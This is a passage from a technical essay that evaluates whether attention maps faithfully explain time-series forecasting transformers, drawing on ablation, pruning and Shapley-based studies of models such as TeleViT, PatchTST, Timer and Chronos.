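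$R$ was negative for the vast majority of test samples, even among those where the text improved the forecast. Anyone who used the attention map to find the informative words would usually have picked the wrong ones. This is strong evidence against using these maps to show what a forecasting model learned from a text.

Li and colleagues may be right to conclude that redundant words distract the model, but a negative $R$ doesn't prove it. An attention sink would also make $R$ negative. If one redundant token in the example took 60 percent of the weight and the other 99 tokens shared the rest evenly, $R$ would be −0.97, even though the model would have no preference among those 99. Forecasters of this kind also usually pass the text through a language model first, so the vector at a redundant word may already contain information from the signal words around it. In either case, the forecaster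 could make good use of the signal while $R$ stayed negative.

A second experiment provides better evidence of distraction. Li and colleagues compared forecasters that received the full text, only the signal tokens, or the original statistics as numbers. The error was lower with the signal tokens than with the full text, so the redundant words did some harm. But the numbers worked much better than either. A phrase like "significant rise" doesn't specify how large the rise will be, so a forecaster could attend to the right words and still gain little from them.

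### Wildfires and distant weather

Another way to test an attention map is to compare it with how the model performs without some of its inputs. *TeleViT1.0* (Prapas, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that forecasts where vegetation will burn, up to about four months ahead. It receives detailed conditions for one region (25 tokens), a coarse map of the whole world (72 tokens), and ten months of values for ten climate indices, including several that track El Niño (100 tokens). The final layer makes the forecast from the regional tokens alone, so global information can only reach them through attention.

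Prapas and colleagues applied attention rollout and averaged the weights from the regional tokens to each kind of input. Regional tokens received the most weight, global tokens less, and climate indices generally the least. The researchers infer that the model relies mainly on local information and uses only coarse information about the rest of the world.

Rollout's identity matrices favour a token's own content, but in this model they would contribute little to the result. If attention were even in all eight layers, the average regional token would get only about 3 percent more weight than the average global one. A clear preference for regional tokens must therefore come from the attention weights.

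Averaging over tokens is a bigger problem because the three groups differ in size. If the regional tokens had an average weight of 0.02, together they would hold half the total weight, and the other 172 tokens would share the other half at about 0.003 each. A chart of averages would show regional tokens with about seven times the weight of the rest, even though both sets received the same total. Adding up the weights within each group would better measure how much attention goes to global information.

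Prapas and colleagues trained models with different combinations of inputs to see whether the extra ones help. The scores below measure how well each model identifies burned areas in 2019 (area under the precision–recall curve; higher is better).

| Inputs | No lead time | About four months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Region only | 0.617 | 0.582 |
| Region and indices | 0.622 | 0.585 |
| Region and world map | 0.623 | 0.603 |
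| All three | 0.630 | 0.602 |

For forecasts four months ahead, adding the world map raised the score from 0.582 to 0.603. A baseline that uses only how often each place has burned at that time of year scores 0.572, so the map nearly tripled the model's advantage over the baseline, from 0.011 to 0.031. With no lead time, adding the map raised the score by only 0.006. Global information seems to help more at longer range, yet regional tokens received more attention at both ranges.

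An input that gets little attention can evidently still be useful. But the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs. As with *UniCast*, the scores also come from separately trained models, so comparing them doesn't show how much a particular forecast depends on the world map.

One could test that by keeping the trained model and replacing the world map with one from the same week of another year. This would preserve the season, which may be most of what the map provides. Using integrated gradients, Prapas and colleagues found that solar radiation was the most important global variable, and they suggest that it indicates the time of year. If the forecasts got worse with another year's map, the model must also be using conditions specific to the original year.

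Prapas and colleagues warn against reading causes into their maps. For example, in a forecast for southeastern Africa, attention to East Asia or to the state of the Arctic two months earlier would not imply that either affects African fires. They add that the weights on global and index tokens are too low and too similar to justify singling any out. Their conclusion that the model relies mainly on local information needs similar caution because it also rests on attention weights. They used integrated gradients to rank variables within the regional data and within the world map, but not to compare the two.

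### Scoring explanations of crop yields

*Intrinsic Explainability of Multimodal Learning for Crop Yield Prediction* (Najjar, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) uses formal scores to compare rollout with other methods. Its model estimates yields for ten-metre squares of farmland to fill gaps in past records, so it isn't strictly a forecaster, but it combines inputs in a similar way. One transformer processes satellite images from the growing season, another processes daily weather, and two small feed-forward networks process soil and terrain data. A final linear layer combines the four outputs.

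The researchers compared three ways of ranking dates in the satellite and weather series. These were rollout, Chefer and colleagues' second gradient method, and Shapley sampling, which replaces dates with average values in random combinations and measures the effect on the prediction. They scored each method in two ways:

- **Infidelity** measures whether the scores predict what happens when the input changes. If a change $\Delta$ to the input $x$ alters the output $f$, and $\phi$ holds the importance scores, infidelity in its usual form is the average of $\big(\Delta\cdot\phi - (f(x)-f(x-\Delta))\big)^2$ over many changes.
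- **Sensitivity** measures how much the importance scores move when the input changes slightly.

Lower scores are better for both infidelity and sensitivity. On corn fields, infidelity was low for all three methods, while sensitivity was lowest for rollout and highest for the gradient method. Rollout was also the most stable on the other crops tested, except for soybeans in Argentina. Najjar and colleagues recommend rollout because it is stable and fast and uses the model's internal workings directly.

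The scores give only limited evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. An explanation that always highlighted the first day of the season would have a perfect sensitivity score, whatever the model did. Low infidelity is better evidence, but here it didn't distinguish between the methods, and it can be low just because the predictions barely change. If the changes to the input move the predicted yield by only 0.02 tonnes per hectare, importance scores of zero for every date would have an infidelity of 0.0004. Scoring random importance values the same way would show whether a low infidelity is meaningful, but the paper doesn't include this baseline.

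Another experiment in the paper suggests that rollout may reflect the date more than the weather. The researchers trained a small decision tree to predict each day's rollout weight from its temperature, rainfall and number of days until harvest. On one farm, the tree used only the number of days until harvest and accounted for 75 percent of the variation. It predicted a weight of about 0.017 for days 207 to 213 before harvest and 0.004 to 0.006 for the rest. Those days seem to fall near the start of the series, so their position may explain their weight, but they could also matter for the crop. A tree for another farm did use temperature. Giving those days the weather of a different week would help separate the two explanations.

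Rollout can't rank the four kinds of input against each other, because no token from one series attends to another. For this comparison, Najjar and colleagues used Shapley sampling and a new method that divides up the sum in the final layer. Averaged over 50 corn fields, the results in percent were:

| Input | Shapley sampling | Share of the final sum |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 89.5 | 29.4 |
| Weather | 7.9 | 14.2 |
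| Soil | below 2 | 41.3 |
| Terrain | below 1 | 15.1 |

One method attributes almost all the importance to satellite images, and the other ranks them below soil. The researchers say the methods disagree because the second uses only the final layer. A difference in baseline probably contributes too. Suppose the soil network adds 4 tonnes to every prediction, and the satellite network adds 3 tonnes on average but 5 on a particular square. Soil then supplies 4 of the 9 tonnes predicted for that square, or 44 percent, but the satellite images account for the whole difference between that square and an average one. Both calculations are correct, so a report of an input's importance needs to state the baseline.

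### Does the forecast need attention at all?

All these explanations assume that the attention weights matter to the forecast. Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, tested this by training forecasters with attention simplified or removed. In one version, each token gave equal weight to every token, and in another, each token attended only to itself. A third removed the attention output, so that only the feed-forward networks processed the patches before the final layer combined them.

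The table shows the mean squared error of PatchTST, which divides a series into patches, for predictions 96 steps ahead. The four ETT datasets contain measurements from electrical transformers in power grids.

| Dataset | Normal attention | Equal weights | Only itself | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.384 |
| ETTh2 | 0.306 | 0.295 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| ETTm1 | 0.304 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
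| ETTm2 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Weather | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

Removing attention from PatchTST left its error unchanged on one dataset and lowered it on the other four. The paper prints identical figures for iTransformer, presumably by mistake, so they don't count as a second confirmation. Since PatchTST forecasts at least as well without attention on these datasets, a heatmap of its attention can't explain why its forecasts on them are accurate.

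A model trained without attention can learn to compensate, so this doesn't show that the ordinary version ignores its attention weights. Liang and colleagues therefore also disturbed the attention of an already trained model by adding noise to the scores and moving the weights towards equal shares. The error hardly changed, even when they made the weights equal, while similar disturbances to the feed-forward networks raised it considerably. This is more direct evidence, although an average error could hide changes to individual forecasts that cancel out.

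The same kind of test gave a very different result on an image classifier, so the test can detect when a model depends on its attention weights. Making the weights equal in all eight layers of a vision transformer cut its accuracy from 89.8 to 33.4 percent. Making them equal in just the first four layers lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 45.6 points for the last four.

Liang and colleagues also made an artificial series in which attention should have been useful. It was a sine wave with regular pulses, where the size of each pulse determined the likely size of the next, so a model would need to look up the most recent pulse to apply the rule. PatchTST gave patches with pulses about the same attention as patches without them, and its predictions showed that it hadn't learned the rule. The attention map correctly suggested that something was missing, and such maps may be more reliable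 for detecting problems like this than for confirming that a model works.

The result doesn't extend to every forecaster. Removing attention from Timer, a large model trained on many time series, raised its error on electricity consumption by 16 percent, from 0.133 to 0.154. Giving all patches equal weight raised it only to 0.135. Timer evidently needs to combine information from different patches, but on this dataset it hardly matters which patches get more weight. For Lag-Llama, another large model, removing attention nearly quadrupled the error on exchange rates, from 0.015 to 0.059, but lowered it on hospital data from 0.120 to 0.072.

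None of these tests covers cross-attention to a separate text. If a news report can reach the forecast only through attention, removing attention also removes the report. Replacing the learned weights with equal weights would be more informative, because the report would still reach the forecast.

### Which heads can go?

Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, removed parts of five large forecasters without retraining them. They tested four of the models on a benchmark of 144,000 series and the fifth, Chronos, mainly on chaotic systems. The middle layers of each network mattered least. The table shows how much the error rose when they removed many heads at once, in some cases along with a few feed-forward networks.

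| Model | Heads removed (%) | Feed-forward networks removed | Rise in error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Toto | 29 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Toto | 43 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42 | 6 | 10.7 |

These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same benchmark to decide how many heads to remove from each layer. But the choice of heads clearly matters. Removing the same number of random heads from the middle layers of TimesFM ruined its forecasts in the examples shown. Removing every head in its first layer raised the error by at least 25 percent on almost all datasets, while doing the same to one of its middle layers made almost no difference.

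To choose heads within a layer, Bao and colleagues used a property of each head's combined query and key matrix called the stable rank. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest of the matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2} .$$

A head's stable rank equals 1 when a single direction determines its attention scores and is higher when many directions contribute. In many of the layers least affected by removing heads, the heads that could be removed were those with a high stable rank. Bao and colleagues suggest that these heads spread their attention widely and mostly smooth the series, but they found no consistent trend across layers.

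If removing a head doesn't harm the forecast, a map of its attention is weak evidence of why the model made that forecast. The head may still contribute in the intact model, since other heads can compensate when it is removed. But these models can lose so many heads without harm that a researcher who picks one at random has a good chance of displaying one the forecast doesn't need.

### Heads that copy the past

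Bao and colleagues also found a case where attention maps helped to explain forecasts. Chronos often continues a series by repeating a stretch of its history. Some of its cross-attention heads put most of their weight on one earlier moment, which moves forward by one step each time the model predicts another step. On a map, this makes a diagonal line. (The paper calls these maps "attention rollouts", but they show one head's weights over successive predictions, not a product across layers.)

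The diagonal in the attention map suggests that the head finds a matching stretch of history and copies what came next. If so, removing the head should stop the repetition. In the paper's examples, removing a single sharply focused head broke up the forecast, while removing heads with widely spread attention left the repetition intact. This comes much closer to the standard researchers apply to induction heads in language models, because ablation supported what the map suggested about the head's function.

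The evidence is still limited to a few forecasts chosen as examples. In one of them, where Chronos predicted an average value, removing a focused head made little difference. A stronger test would be to alter the stretch of history that the head attends to and check whether the change appears in the forecast.

Focused attention alone isn't enough to identify a copying head. In a small version of Chronos-Bolt, Bao and colleagues found heads that concentrated on one fixed patch or on the special token that acts as an attention sink. In one layer, they could remove several of these heads with little effect, but the head focused on the special token and a copying head were among the hardest to remove. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the special token has a large value vector.

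The usual test for induction heads didn't reliably find the sharply focused heads either. Of Chronos's 144 cross-attention heads, 12 passed the test and ten were sharply focused, with only two in both groups. These counts depend on the chosen thresholds, but a test designed for language models can evidently miss heads that matter in a forecasting model.

### Exact contributions without attention

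Some forecasters allow an exact breakdown of each prediction, which makes attention maps unnecessary for finding out how much each input contributed. The crop-yield model is one. Its four networks process their inputs separately, and the final layer adds up the results, so its prediction has the form

$$\hat y = b + \sum_m c_m(x_m),$$

where $b$ is a constant, $x_m$ is one kind of input and $c_m(x_m)$ is what it adds to the predicted yield.

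Shapley values usually need many runs because an input's effect can depend on which other inputs are present. In this model, each kind of input adds the same amount whatever the others contain. Its exact Shapley value is therefore just the change from a chosen baseline $x_m^0$:

$$\phi_m = c_m(x_m) - c_m(x_m^0).$$

In the earlier example, soil would get $4 - 4 = 0$ tonnes and the satellite images $5 - 3 = 2$ tonnes. The calculation needs no sampling and would replace both columns of conflicting percentages with contributions in tonnes, relative to a stated baseline.

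The same approach works for individual patches in PatchTST without attention. Each patch passes through the feed-forward networks on its own, and the final linear layer adds up the results. If $g_p$ stands for those networks, including any position signal, and $W_p$ is the part of the final layer that handles patch $p$, the forecast is

$$\hat y = b + \sum_p W_p\, g_p(x_p), \qquad \phi_p = W_p\big(g_p(x_p) - g_p(x_p^0)\big).$$

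Each $\phi_p$ is a list with one entry per forecast step, so it can show that last Monday raised the forecast for 6 p.m. and lowered the one for 3 a.m. An attention weight can't do this because it has no sign and no units. The breakdown is exact only if the patches don't overlap and if any rescaling of the whole series stays fixed when a patch changes.

With attention switched on, one can still divide the forecast exactly among the final patch vectors. But each vector may contain information from several patches, so the breakdown no longer shows how much each input patch contributed.

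Exact Shapley values are also practical for models whose inputs interact, if there are only a few groups of inputs. TeleViT has three kinds of input, so there are eight combinations of real and replaced inputs. Running the trained model on all eight would give the exact contribution of the world map to a forecast, relative to the chosen replacement, including anything the map adds only in combination with the climate indices. Treating each of the 24 hours in the Panama model as a separate input would require almost 17 million combinations, which makes sampling necessary.

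A model built to allow exact breakdowns of its forecasts may be less accurate. Removing attention didn't make PatchTST's forecasts worse, but it did make Timer's worse. A company that depends on forecasts like Timer's might therefore reasonably keep attention and test the explanations drawn from it by changing the inputs.
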